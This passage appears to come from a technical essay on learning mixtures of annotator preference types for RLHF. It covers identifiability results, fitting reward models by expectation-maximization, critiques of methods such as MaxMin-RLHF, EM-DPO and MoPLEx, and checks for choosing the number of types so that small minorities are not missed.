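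A mixture with a few types needs far fewer answers per person, because annotators of the same type supply information about each other. Suppose there are two types and everyone answers the same two questions. The unknowns are one mixture weight and four choice probabilities, but the answers supply only three independent frequencies. With three questions there are seven unknowns and seven frequencies. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, proved that $K$ types are identifiable from

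$$2\lceil \log_2 K\rceil + 1$$

binary questions, except at special parameter values, such as when two types answer a question identically. That is three questions for two types, five for four types and seven for eight. The theorem assumes that a person's answers are independent once their type is known, and it requires nothing of the reward function.

If rewards are linear in known features, even fewer comparisons are enough. Ge and colleagues prove that two per person identify the entire distribution of preference vectors, whether or not it consists of distinct types. Two are enough because linearity makes a person's answers to every possible pair depend on one vector, and because the proof assumes the developer can ask about any direction.

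These minimums assume an unlimited number of annotators, and they apply to learning the types' rewards and shares. Sorting individual annotators into types is harder. If two equally common types choose a given response with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 on every question, classifying an annotator from one answer is right 60% of the time, from 11 answers 75%, and from 25 answers 85%. A developer can therefore learn what each type prefers long before knowing which annotators belong to it. But when the number of annotators is limited, uncertain membership makes the estimates worse, especially for a small type, which has few members to average over.

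### Choosing the best of three

On platforms where each annotator appears only once, the developer can ask for the best of three responses instead of the better of two. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long response. Half of the annotators prefer longer responses and half prefer shorter ones, with a reward gap of 2.2 between neighboring lengths. Overall, the annotators split 50:50 on every pair, as they would if they were indifferent. When choosing among all three, each type picks the medium response only 10% of the time, while indifferent annotators would pick it 33% of the time, so its low share shows that the population is divided.

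More generally, suppose $n$ responses have similar rewards and let $u_i$ be the reward of response $i$ minus the average reward of the $n$. An annotator picks response $i$ with probability

$$P(i) \approx \frac1n\left[1 + u_i + \tfrac12\Big(u_i^2 - \frac1n\sum_{j} u_j^2\Big)\right].$$

With two responses, $u_1 = -u_2$, so the squared terms cancel exactly. With three responses, the squared terms usually remain. They are the same for $\theta$ and $-\theta$, so opposite types no longer cancel.

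Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved the full result in 2012 for a standard econometric choice model, and Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for preference data. One choice per person, from an unlimited number of people, identifies the density of preference vectors under these conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three responses, and people choose by the logistic rule with rewards linear in known features.
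- The features of each response vary over an open set that includes zero.
- Preference vectors are independent of the features of the responses that people see.
- The moments $m_l = \int \|\theta\|^l f(\theta)\,d\theta$ are finite and do not grow too fast, in the sense that $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l} = \infty$.

Any finite set of types meets the moment condition. A developer can arrange independence by assigning prompts and responses at random. The condition on features is the hardest to meet, because text does not vary freely in every direction. Chidambaram and colleagues interpret it as a need for variation along several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmfulness. This is reasonable advice, but it is weaker than the theorem's condition.

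*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without using features. It assumes that people's utilities for a fixed list of items follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise choices cannot reveal how utilities for different items correlate. For instance, if all the average utilities are equal, every pair splits 50:50 whatever the correlations are. Best-of-three choices determine the averages and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary level and scale.

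Another theorem seems to contradict these results. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 2016 proof by Zhao and colleagues about annotators who rank $m$ responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. A mixture of $k$ types is not identifiable if $m \le 2k-1$, so complete rankings of three responses cannot identify even two types.

The two theorems differ in what they assume about rewards. Zhao and colleagues fix the $m$ responses and let each type give them any rewards, so there is no other evidence about those rewards. Fox and co-authors assume that the same preference vector governs choices among infinitely many triples, so each triple adds evidence about it. The normal distribution assumed by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues similarly limits how varied the population can be. Best-of-three is therefore enough only when some assumption connects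 people's choices across responses. A flexible reward model connects them much more loosely than a linear one does.

Li and colleagues give an example of two populations that rankings of three responses cannot tell apart. In one, half of the annotators rank four responses as A, B, C, D and the other half as B, A, D, C. In the other, the two rankings are A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The populations differ only in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no set of three responses includes both pairs. A developer could learn this from full rankings of all four responses, or from two binary comparisons by the same annotator, one on each pair. Li and colleagues treat every ranking as a fresh draw from the mixture, so their limit does not apply to a developer who can link several answers to one person.

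They also tested a small language model on synthetic rankings from two to four types. When there were three or four types, the model sorted rankings into types no better than chance using pairs alone, but longer rankings let it recover the types.

A single answer can also be enough if it records how strongly the person feels. Ge and colleagues show that one question per person can identify the distribution if people respond only when their preference is strong. People with $\theta$ and $-\theta$ then both answer, while indifferent people do not.

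### Pairs against triples on personality data

Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether triples help in practice. They used a set of 990 phrases, called MPI, in which each phrase has a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. They simulated three types of annotator, each with a weight for every trait:

$$P_1 = (3, 0, 2, 0, -2.5), \qquad P_2 = -P_1, \qquad P_3 = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0).$$

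The types made up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. Each simulated annotator made one choice, from either two or three phrases. EM-DPO, an expectation-maximization method that trains one policy per type, then fitted policies to each dataset. The table shows the share of each type's test comparisons that the policies predicted correctly.

| Training | $P_1$ (30%) | $P_2$ (30%) | $P_3$ (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
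| One policy for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| Types fitted from pairs | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| Types fitted from triples | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| True types known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

The single policy predicts $P_3$ better than either fitted mixture does because $P_1$ and $P_2$, which are opposites of equal size, cancel in the pooled pairs as described above, leaving only $P_3$'s preferences, somewhat diluted. The policy therefore suits $P_3$, the 40% type, fairly well, but predicts the preferences of the other 60% of annotators little better than chance. Triples raise the accuracy for the worst-served type from 0.512 to 0.584, while pairs raise it only to 0.515. The direction of these results agrees with the theory.

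The size of the effect is less convincing. Chidambaram and colleagues give no error bars. If each accuracy comes from the 256 evaluation examples listed in their settings, its standard error is about 0.03, and no single difference between pairs and triples is clearly more than chance. Choosing from three phrases also gives more information than choosing from two, whatever the types are. A cruder method that grouped annotators by the text they chose also gained 0.01 to 0.02 from triples. The scoring favors mixtures because it gives each type whichever fitted policy suits it best.

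Even with triples, accuracy on the two opposed types remains about 18 points below what known labels allow. Identifiability guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data, and in a finite sample, one choice per person gives an algorithm little information. Collecting several linked answers from each annotator would probably have helped more, but the experiment did not test this on these types.

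### A data-collection checklist

A developer who plans to fit types should settle the following before annotation starts, since most of it is impossible to add afterwards:

- Store a persistent annotator code with every comparison. An arbitrary number is enough, and names are unnecessary.
- Collect several answers from each person. Treat $2\lceil\log_2 K\rceil+1$ as a bare minimum for $K$ types, and plan for dozens if the types differ only slightly on each question.
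- Give all annotators some questions in common, and repeat a few of them after enough time for people to forget their first answers.
- Assign prompts and responses to annotators at random.
- Include responses that separate qualities which usually go together, such as short but enthusiastic reviews alongside long ones.
- Ask for the best of three, or a longer ranking, when people will answer only once. Keep each ranking whole when storing it.
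- Let annotators decline to choose, and record how strong their preference is. Halpern and colleagues add that the time a person takes to answer can also carry information about strength.
- Recruit enough people to include the smallest type that matters. Among 40 annotators, the size of the InstructGPT labeling team, a type with a 5% share would have about two members, and no number of comparisons from those two would show what the rest of their type wants.

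## Fitting several reward models by expectation-maximization

Even with good data, fitting one reward model per annotator type is a circular problem. A developer who knew each annotator's type could train an ordinary reward model on each type's comparisons, but inferring the types from annotators' choices requires the reward models. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two tasks. The expectation step (E-step) estimates each annotator's type from their choices and the current reward models, and the maximization step (M-step) refits the reward models using those estimates.

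### The E-step and the M-step

In the mixture likelihood $L$ given earlier, write $L_{ik}$ for the inner product, which is the probability that type $k$'s current reward model gives to all of annotator $i$'s choices. The logarithm of $L$ is then

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k L_{ik}.$$

The sum over types sits inside the logarithm, so the best reward model for one type depends on all the others. EM gets around this by first computing each annotator's responsibilities with Bayes' rule:

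$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{l} \eta_l L_{il}}.$$

This is the E-step.

The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and maximizes

$$Q = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \gamma_{ik}\Big[\log \eta_k + \sum_{j} \log \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y^{w}_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y^{l}_{ij})\big)\Big].$$

This is the log-likelihood for known types, averaged over the estimated types. The logarithm is now inside the sum, so the problem splits into separate parts. The new mixture weights maximize $\sum_k n_k \log \eta_k$, where $n_k = \sum_i \gamma_{ik}$, subject to summing to one. At the maximum, $n_k/\eta_k$ is the same for every type, so each type's new weight is its average responsibility, $\eta_k = n_k/n$.

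Each $r_k$ is fitted by standard reward-model training, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss with annotator $i$'s comparisons weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. Every annotator counts once toward $\eta_k$ but once per comparison toward $r_k$, so a single annotator with many comparisons can largely determine the reward for a small type. Capping the number of comparisons per person limits this.

### Why a round cannot lower the likelihood

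Take any non-negative numbers $q_{ik}$ that sum to one over the types. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\log \sum_k \eta_k L_{ik} \;\ge\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{\eta_k L_{ik}}{q_{ik}}.$$

The difference between the two sides is exactly the KL divergence from $q_i$ to $\gamma_i$, so they are equal when $q_i = \gamma_i$. Let $B(q,\theta)$ be the right-hand side summed over annotators, where $\theta$ stands for all the mixture weights and reward models. If one round of EM moves $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then

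$$\ell(\theta') \;\ge\; B(\gamma,\theta') \;\ge\; B(\gamma,\theta) \;=\; \ell(\theta).$$

The first inequality is the bound above. The second holds because the M-step maximizes $B$, which differs from $Q$ only by a term that does not involve $\theta$. The final equality holds because the E-step computed $\gamma$ at $\theta$. The second inequality holds as long as the M-step does not lower $B$, so a partial M-step that increases $B$ is enough.

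The guarantee concerns only the likelihood, so the algorithm can still stop at a local maximum or a saddle point. One saddle point is very easy to reach. If all $K$ reward models start out identical, $L_{ik}$ is the same for every type $k$, and each responsibility equals that type's mixture weight. The M-step then trains all the models on the same problem, so they stay identical and EM returns $K$ copies of the single-reward baseline.

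The algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues starts from $K$ identical copies of the reference policy with equal weights, so if followed literally, it would separate the types only through randomness in training. In their experiments, they avoid this by taking the first assignments from K-means, a standard clustering method. They also warn that the result depends on where EM starts. The usual precaution is to run it from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

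### What a neural reward model changes

With a neural network, the M-step takes a limited number of gradient steps on small batches and may not raise $B$. Early stopping and weight decay also keep it short of the maximum by design. The developer can recover most of the guarantee that $\ell$ does not fall with little extra computation, because the next E-step computes every $L_{ik}$ anyway and $\ell$ follows from them. If $\ell$ has fallen, the developer can discard the round and repeat it with a smaller learning rate.

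Overfitting is a worse problem, because it makes $\ell$ rise. Suppose an annotator with ten comparisons has responsibilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two equally common types. Both reward models train on them, the first with more weight. If the first model then gives each of the annotator's choices a probability of 0.9 and the second gives 0.8, the likelihood ratio is $(0.9/0.8)^{10} \approx 3.2$ and the first responsibility rises to 0.76. It may rise only because the first model memorized more of this person's answers. After a few rounds the annotator is fixed in one type, even though the responsibilities started out nearly even.

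One remedy is to split each annotator's comparisons, train on one part, and compute responsibilities from the other. The proof above then no longer applies, because it requires both steps to use the same data, but I expect the split to be worthwhile for a large network. It matters most for small types, whose reward models have the fewest comparisons and memorize them most easily.

### One annotator's responsibilities, worked through

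Suppose the majority type has a weight of 0.8 and the minority type 0.2. An annotator has made four choices. The majority's reward model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the minority's gives each of them 0.6. The likelihoods are

$$L_{\text{maj}} = 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.060, \qquad L_{\text{min}} = 0.6^4 = 0.130.$$

The minority model explains the choices about twice as well. A hard assignment that compares only these two numbers puts the annotator in the minority. But there are four times as many majority annotators, and

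$$\gamma_{\text{min}} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.130}{0.8 \times 0.060 + 0.2 \times 0.130} = 0.35.$$

The annotator probably belongs to the majority. With soft assignment, the next M-step trains the majority's reward model on these four comparisons at 65% weight and the minority's at 35%.

### How many comparisons it takes to place someone

Taking the logarithm of the odds between two types turns the products into sums. Each comparison adds the log of the ratio between the two types' probabilities of making the observed choice. If two types pick a given response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, each choice moves the log-odds up or down by $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ nats. An annotator's choices move the log-odds toward their true type 70% of the time, so each comparison adds $(0.7 - 0.3) \times 0.85 = 0.34$ nats in favor of that type on average.

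The log-odds for a type with a 20% share start at $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. A responsibility of 95% corresponds to $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, which is 4.33 nats higher and takes about 13 comparisons to reach. A majority annotator starts with favorable log-odds and needs only about 5 comparisons to reach 95% responsibility for the majority type. With short records, EM therefore identifies majority members well before minority members.

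Thirteen is an average, and chance has a large effect with so few comparisons. After 13 comparisons, about one true minority member in six still has a responsibility below one half. Nine in ten reach 95% only after around 30 comparisons.

The number of comparisons needed rises slowly as a type becomes rarer. A type that makes up 2% of annotators needs about 20 on average. The number rises much faster as the types become more similar. If they choose a given response with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, each comparison adds only 0.08 nats of evidence, and the average needed is 53. Pairs on which the types agree add no evidence, so if the types differ on only one pair in four, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the average rises from 13 to about 52.

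All these figures assume that the reward models are correct, but EM has to learn those models from the same data. The figures also assume that annotators of one type differ only by noise. Real annotators have individual habits, and EM counts a habit that shows up in 20 comparisons as 20 independent pieces of evidence. Responsibilities near 0 or 1 are therefore likely to be too extreme.

### What hard assignment does to the rewards

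Hard assignment replaces each annotator's responsibilities with a one for the best-fitting type and zeros elsewhere. In its simplest form it maximizes

$$\sum_i \max_k \log L_{ik}$$

instead of $\ell$. Alternating between assigning and refitting never lowers this quantity either, provided the refit succeeds. But it is a different quantity, and when types overlap its maximum is in the wrong place.

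Suppose a 20% minority picks its favored response 70% of the time and the majority picks that same response 30% of the time. Each annotator makes five such comparisons, and the number of annotators is unlimited. Starting from the true values, the methods converge as follows.

| Assignment | Fitted minority share | Minority picks its favored response | Majority picks that response |
|---|---|---|---|
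| Soft | 20% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Hard, without mixture weights | 30% | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Hard, with mixture weights | 13% | 0.85 | 0.31 |

Soft assignment stays at the true parameter values because, at those values, an average weighted by responsibility equals an average over the type's real members. The two averages are equal since $\gamma_{ik}$ times the overall probability of an annotator's choices equals $\eta_k$ times the probability of those choices under type $k$.

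Without mixture weights, hard assignment puts anyone who picked the minority's response at least three times out of five into the minority. Many majority annotators meet this threshold by chance, and they make up 44% of the fitted minority type. The figure of 0.71 looks right only because two errors cancel. The misplaced annotators dilute the minority's preference, while selecting people for their minority-looking choices exaggerates it. On a new comparison, the people assigned to the minority would pick its response 52% of the time.

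Adding the weights raises the threshold to four picks out of five. The group is purer, but it leaves out many true members and keeps the most extreme records. The fitted reward gap is 1.77, about double the true gap of 0.85. An inflated gap can also affect the policy, because a max-min rule compares the types' rewards and the error can change which type looks worst off.

Hard assignment can produce types where there are none. If every annotator were indifferent and answered five comparisons by coin toss, sorting them by their majority pick would give two equal groups that appear to choose a response with probabilities 0.69 and 0.31. Recruiting more annotators would not help, because each one adds another assignment to fit. Collecting more comparisons from each annotator does reduce the error. In the example with a 20% minority, going from 5 comparisons per annotator to 25 cuts the misplaced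 share of the fitted minority from 44% to about 7%.

When annotators have long records, responsibilities are close to 0 or 1 anyway. Hard assignment then has the advantage of needing less computation, because its M-step trains one model on each comparison, while a soft M-step trains all $K$. I see little reason to use hard assignment for a minority with short records.

### Four published algorithms

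The published methods differ in what they assign to a type, in how they assign it and in what they fit afterwards.

| Method | Unit assigned | Assignment | Mixture weights | Fitted for each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Annotator | Hard | No | Reward model |
| EM-DPO | Annotator | Soft | Yes | Policy |
| Clustering over a shared representation | Annotator | Hard | No | Weights on shared features, then a policy |
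| MoPLEx | Ranking | Soft | Yes | Adapter on a base model |

**MaxMin-RLHF** (Chakraborty and colleagues) starts its reward stage with $K$ pretrained reward models. Each round assigns every annotator to the type with the largest $L_{ik}$, then trains each type's model on its annotators' comparisons. The rounds repeat until the assignments stop changing. The paper calls this an EM algorithm, but it uses neither responsibilities nor mixture weights, so the 30% row in the table above describes it. A type that is assigned no annotators in some round gets no training data in that round and may never recover.

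The clustering test could not reveal the missing weights because it split 60 simulated annotators evenly between two types, and equal weights cancel. The paper varied the ratio of majority to minority up to 10:1, but only for the single-reward baseline. At 10:1 the omitted term is $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats, about as much evidence as seven comparisons provide when the two types choose an option with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Adding $\log\eta_k$ to each log-likelihood and using responsibilities in place of the maximum would fix this in one line of code.

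**EM-DPO.** Chidambaram and colleagues use the E-step and M-step derived above, but replace each reward model with a policy. As in DPO, the scaled log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as type $k$'s reward. For a choice $y_w$ from a set $S$ of two or more responses, type $k$'s probability is

$$P_k(y_w \mid S) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\big)}{\sum_{y\in S}\exp\big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\big)},$$

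which covers pairs and best-of-three choices alike. The E-step multiplies these probabilities over an annotator's choices. The M-step is DPO with each comparison weighted by its annotator's responsibility. The output is $K$ policies and a table of responsibilities.

The printed algorithm omits $\beta$ from this formula, although the derivation in the appendix includes it. Either version works if the E-step and M-step use the same one. With policies trained at $\beta = 0.1$, an E-step without $\beta$ would multiply every reward gap by ten, so a 60% preference would become a 98% one and the responsibilities would be overconfident.

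Chidambaram and colleagues claim that EM-DPO has better theoretical guarantees than hard clustering. The table above supports this if "better" means that EM-DPO is designed to estimate the right answer, but it doesn't show that EM-DPO will find that answer, particularly with neural policies and K-means initialization.

**Clustering over a shared representation.** Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, divide the work differently. They first fit a reward for every individual annotator, of the form

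$$r_i(x,y) = \langle \theta_i,\, \psi_\omega(x,y)\rangle,$$

where $\psi_\omega$ turns a response into a short list of $q$ features that all annotators share, and $\theta_i$ holds one person's weights on them. They then freeze $\psi_\omega$, discard the individual weights and look for $K$ weight vectors that maximize $\sum_i \max_k \log L_{ik}$. Each annotator joins the type that fits best, and each type gets its own policy.

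This is the same hard objective as in MaxMin-RLHF, with far fewer numbers to fit per type. Park and colleagues also bound how far the resulting policies fall short of the annotators' own best policies. With $m$ comparisons per annotator, and leaving out constants, the average shortfall is at most

$$\Big(\frac{\log K + qK\log(m/q)}{m} + E + D^2\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Here $E$ is the error in learning the shared features, which shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. $D$ is the average mismatch between an annotator and their assigned type, measured by the largest possible difference in how well a single reward function fits the annotator's choices and the type's choices. Adding types leaves less data for each one, which raises the first term, but it also makes the types less coarse, which lowers $D$.

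Two features of the bound matter for a minority. The first term depends on the number of comparisons per annotator, so recruiting more people does not reduce it. Park and colleagues attribute this partly to their proof, which has to hold for every possible assignment of annotators. The bound also covers an average over annotators, so a type that makes up 2% of them could do very badly while the average stayed small.

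The test used summaries of Reddit posts and the five workers who had labeled the most, with 5,373 training comparisons each. With that many comparisons per worker, hard assignment is harmless, but the code must add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to store. With Llama 3 8B, two clusters predicted held-out choices significantly better than one shared reward model. Five people are too few to show much about types in a population, but the experiment does provide some evidence about shared parameters, discussed below.

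**MoPLEx.** Li and colleagues fit a mixture to rankings of several responses. Under the Plackett–Luce model, an annotator picks the best response from the full set, then the best of the rest, and so on, and the probability of a ranking is the product of those choices. The algorithm has four parts:

1. For each prompt, generate extra responses from the base model and place them, unordered, below the ones that the annotator ranked.
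2. Compute exact rewards for a few randomly chosen "anchor" responses, and estimate the others from the anchors.
3. Compute responsibilities, as in the E-step above, but separately for each ranking.
4. Update the mixture weights, then train each type's model on all the rankings, weighted by responsibility.

The third part ignores which answers came from the same person, which loses a lot of information when the data are pairs. For a type with a 20% share and choice probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a single comparison can only move the responsibility from 20% to 37% or 10%. A long ranking contains more evidence than a pair, but a developer who has annotator identifiers should still multiply the probabilities of all of one person's rankings before normalizing.

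The first part is the most questionable. Li and colleagues prove that enough extra responses make the types identifiable, but the proof applies to data in which any response, including a generated one, could be ranked first. In their training data, the algorithm always ranks the generated responses last. No annotator has seen these responses, so they cannot carry information about what annotators want. They may still be useful as extra training signal. In an ablation on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses ranked by criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, they raised ranking accuracy from 70.7% to 75.0%, with standard deviations of about 3 points over three runs.

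Li and colleagues found that over 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones, which supports ranking them last. But up to 19% did not, and a type with unusual tastes could account for more than its share of these. If the base model wrote a short review that the brevity type would love, the algorithm would train that type's reward model to score it last.

The second part saves computation. Scoring $m$ responses with $K$ models takes $Km$ passes through a language model, so the algorithm runs only the anchors exactly. For another response $y$ and an anchor $y_0$ it uses

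$$r(x,y) \approx r(x,y_0) + \big\langle \nabla_h r(x,y_0),\; h(x,y) - h(x,y_0)\big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at the model's input, and then averages the estimates over the anchors. With two anchors, this halved the running time and cut memory use to a third.

Li and colleagues report an error under 5%, but this is the average squared relative error. At the largest distances they tested, where the inputs differ by 20–25%, the squared error is 4.0–4.8%, which corresponds to a typical error of 20–22% in the reward. Ranking probabilities depend on differences between rewards, and an error of that size could easily exceed the difference between two similar responses. In practice the approximation seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, from 75.6% with exact computation to 75.0% on UltraFeedback. That average could still hide errors on the close comparisons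 that separate similar types.

### Sharing parameters across types

Each type can have its own complete reward model, or the types can share everything except a final weight vector, as in Park and colleagues' method. Adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model, fall between these extremes.

Sharing saves memory, but more importantly, it reduces the data needed from each type. Suppose 1,000 annotators make 20 comparisons each. A type that makes up 5% of them has 50 members and 1,000 comparisons. A separate reward model would have to learn from those 1,000 comparisons both what makes a response clear, relevant or rude and how this type weighs such qualities. A shared model can learn the qualities from all 20,000 comparisons and use the 1,000 only for the weights. The small type's comparisons also become harder to memorize, which reduces the locking-in described earlier.

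The price is that the majority largely decides what the shared part learns. Write $\Delta_{ijk}$ for the reward gap that type $k$'s model gives to annotator $i$'s $j$-th choice. The M-step moves the shared parameters $\omega$ in the direction

$$\sum_k \sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \big(1 - \sigma(\Delta_{ijk})\big)\, \nabla_\omega \Delta_{ijk}.$$

A type with 5% of the responsibility contributes roughly 5% of this sum, or somewhat more if the model fits it badly, so a quality that only this type cares about may never become a feature. The type's weight vector then can't represent that quality, its members' choices look like noise, and the E-step spreads those members among the other types. Park and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that annotators' weights are spread evenly over all the shared features, which isn't true when a taste is rare.

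Sharing parameters also couples the M-steps, so the developer must train all the types together rather than independently, as separate models allow. An update that mainly improves the fit for the majority can then change the minority's rewards even though no minority annotator's data changed. The proof that the likelihood cannot fall still holds if the joint step raises $B$, but $B$ can rise while the fit for one type gets worse.

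The Reddit experiment gives some guidance on how much of the model the types should share. Park and colleagues compared freezing the whole language model, so that only the final weights could adapt, with freezing the first 70% of its layers. Freezing only 70% predicted choices better, which suggests that pretrained features were not enough even for five prolific labelers doing one task. For a developer with a small type, a sensible starting point is to train the upper layers on everyone's comparisons, give each type its own weight vector or adapter, and check whether the small type's held-out accuracy improves when its adapter gets larger. If it does, the shared features were missing something needed to predict that type's choices.

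## Choosing the number of types and checking the fit

The number of types, $K$, must be set before EM starts, and EM returns $K$ reward models whether or not the annotators form $K$ groups. The choice of $K$ also limits the second stage, because a welfare rule can only protect types that the first stage produced.

### What K decides for a minority

Suppose three types make up 60%, 30% and 10% of annotators, and the developer fits only two. The fit usually merges the 10% type with whichever type makes the most similar choices overall. Suppose that is the 30% type, and that on some pair, members of the 30% type pick the long response 90% of the time and members of the 10% type pick it 10% of the time. The merged type picks it 70% of the time, so its fitted reward gap is 0.85 in favor of the long response, while the 10% type's true gap is −2.2. If the merged type is worst off, a max-min rule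 pushes the policy toward the long response, which the 10% type tends to reject.

Using too many types does less harm than using too few. If EM splits a type in two and both halves get the same reward function, neither the lowest expected reward across types nor the share-weighted average changes. However, each half has fewer comparisons to train on, and memory use grows with $K$. Li and colleagues varied $K$ on Persona, a dataset of simulated choices from which they took 12 demographic profiles. Ranking accuracy rose from 65.2% with four types to 69.6% with eight and 76.4% with 12, then barely changed, reaching 76.7% with 16. The profiles were of similar size, though, so the test provides little evidence about small types.

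### Why likelihood splits the majority first

The usual way to choose $K$ is to add types for as long as the likelihood improves enough. This works against small groups. Suppose 1,000 annotators each make 20 comparisons, ten about tone and ten about length. On tone, half of the annotators pick the formal response 60% of the time and the other half 40%. On length, 98% of annotators pick the short response 30% of the time and a 2% minority picks it 70% of the time. The minority's disagreement is twice as large, but a second type gains more by capturing the difference in tone:

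| Use of the second type | Expected gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Split everyone by tone | 30 nats |
| Isolate the minority at a 2% share | 11 nats |
| Isolate the minority at a 5% share | 40 nats |

The reason is that log-likelihood is a sum over annotators. Let $p_k$ be type $k$'s choice probability on a given kind of comparison, $\bar p$ the pooled probability and $m$ the number of such comparisons per annotator. The expected gain per annotator from fitting the types separately is at most

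$$\sum_k \eta_k\, m\, \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p),$$

so each type's distinctiveness counts in proportion to its share. A third type need not go to the minority either. Any other mild division of the majority that gains more than 11 nats would come first.

Penalties for complexity make this worse. The penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is half the logarithm of the sample size for each parameter, or 3.5 nats with 1,000 annotators. A new type with one mixture weight and three reward weights would add 14 nats, so developers using BIC would accept the split by tone and reject the minority type. With the Akaike criterion, the penalty is 1 nat per parameter, and they would accept both but still add the split first. Neither penalty means much for a neural reward model with millions of parameters, so developers have to rely on held-out data.

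Held-out totals have the same bias. With 200 new annotators, the expected gain from giving the 2% minority its own type is 2.2 nats with a standard error of 2.9, because only about four of the 200 belong to it. A developer who cares about small types should therefore look at individual annotators as well as the total.

### Several starting points

EM can stop at a poor solution, so the first check is to run it from several starting points. If one start in five isolates the minority, ten starts will all miss it 11% of the time, and 20 starts 1% of the time. When the runs find different groups, the developer should compare the groups and not just keep the run with the highest likelihood. In the example above, the total log-likelihood is about −13,100 nats, so the 11-nat difference from isolating the minority is less than 0.1% of the total. Ordinary variation in neural network training could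 easily be larger.

Better starting points help more than additional random ones. In the example, a single reward model predicts the long response on every length comparison. About 23 annotators would agree with it on three or fewer of their ten comparisons, and 13 of these would be among the 20 minority members. Starting a new type from the annotators whom the current model predicts worst therefore gives EM a good chance of finding the minority.

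Chidambaram and colleagues started from K-means, but suggest annotators' demographics or a language model's guesses about who belongs together as other starting points. In their standalone K-means baseline, they averaged the embeddings of the texts each person preferred, and these averages also depend on which prompts the person saw. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report running their method from more than one starting point.

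### New comparisons and new annotators

The developer can hold out some comparisons from each annotator or hold out whole annotators, and the two tests catch different mistakes. To predict new comparisons by a known annotator, the developer computes responsibilities from that annotator's training comparisons and uses them to weight each type's predictions. A new annotator has no responsibilities yet, so the developer uses the mixture weights $\eta_k$ instead. A useful variant is to compute responsibilities from the new annotator's first few answers and predict the rest.

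If an extra type improves predictions for known annotators but not for new ones, it probably fits the habits of a few individuals, or of one prolific annotator. If the improvement is small and spread over most annotators, EM has split the majority across types. If a minority has been absorbed into a larger type, there will be a group of annotators whose choices the model predicts correctly less than half the time at every $K$ tried.

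The held-out data should also include new prompts. Chidambaram and colleagues tested their method on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of national opinion polls. They wrote 11 versions of each question, trained on eight and kept three for validation and testing. A policy that memorized how each country answers a question would do well on the three held-out versions, but it might fail to predict answers to new questions.

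They chose $K$ on validation data generated from every known group. Accuracy showed no trend as $K$ changed. The reward margin, which is the average gap in fitted reward between the chosen and the rejected response, peaked at $K=4$ or rose only slightly beyond it. They therefore used four types for both datasets, including the personality data, which has three true types. This procedure has two problems. A developer who cannot observe users' types cannot deliberately sample validation users from each one. Scoring each group by its best policy also favors a larger $K$, because with more policies, one is more likely to score high by luck.

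### Stability across refits

A real type should reappear when the developer refits the mixture on a random resample of annotators. The numbering of types is arbitrary, so the developer first matches the types from the two fits and then counts how many annotators stay in the same type. If EM has split a fairly uniform majority into two types, many annotators will switch between those types from one fit to the next.

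Overall agreement between refits can be high even when a small type is lost, which is the failure that matters most. If a type containing 5% of annotators merges into the majority at every refit, the other 95% may still keep their assignments. The developer should compute agreement separately for each type and, for the smallest type, count how many of its members are grouped together again.

A second problem is that both fits see the same answers from each person, so they can agree on a wrong assignment. It is safer to divide each person's comparisons into halves and assign the person twice. But even real types then give modest agreement when records are short. In the earlier example with choice probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, 11 answers placed an annotator correctly 75% of the time, so two separate sets of 11 agree with probability

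$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%,$$

compared with 50% by chance. To interpret such a figure, the developer can simulate annotators from the fitted mixture and from the single reward model, refit both, and see which simulation gives agreement closer to the real data.

### The smallest type and careless annotators

The last check is the size and makeup of the smallest type. A mixture weight of 5% among 1,000 annotators could mean that 50 people clearly belong to the type, or that all 1,000 have a responsibility of 0.05, in which case the type isn't a distinct group. The developer should count the members with responsibilities above, say, 0.9, and check whether one or two people supplied most of the type's comparisons. If the weight falls toward zero during training, the members are usually moving to another type.

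Even a clearly distinct type can have too few members to measure its preferences accurately. If 20 members each answer a common question once and 70% pick the same response, the standard error of that share is about 10 percentage points. Recruiting more annotators can reduce this error, but raising $K$ cannot.

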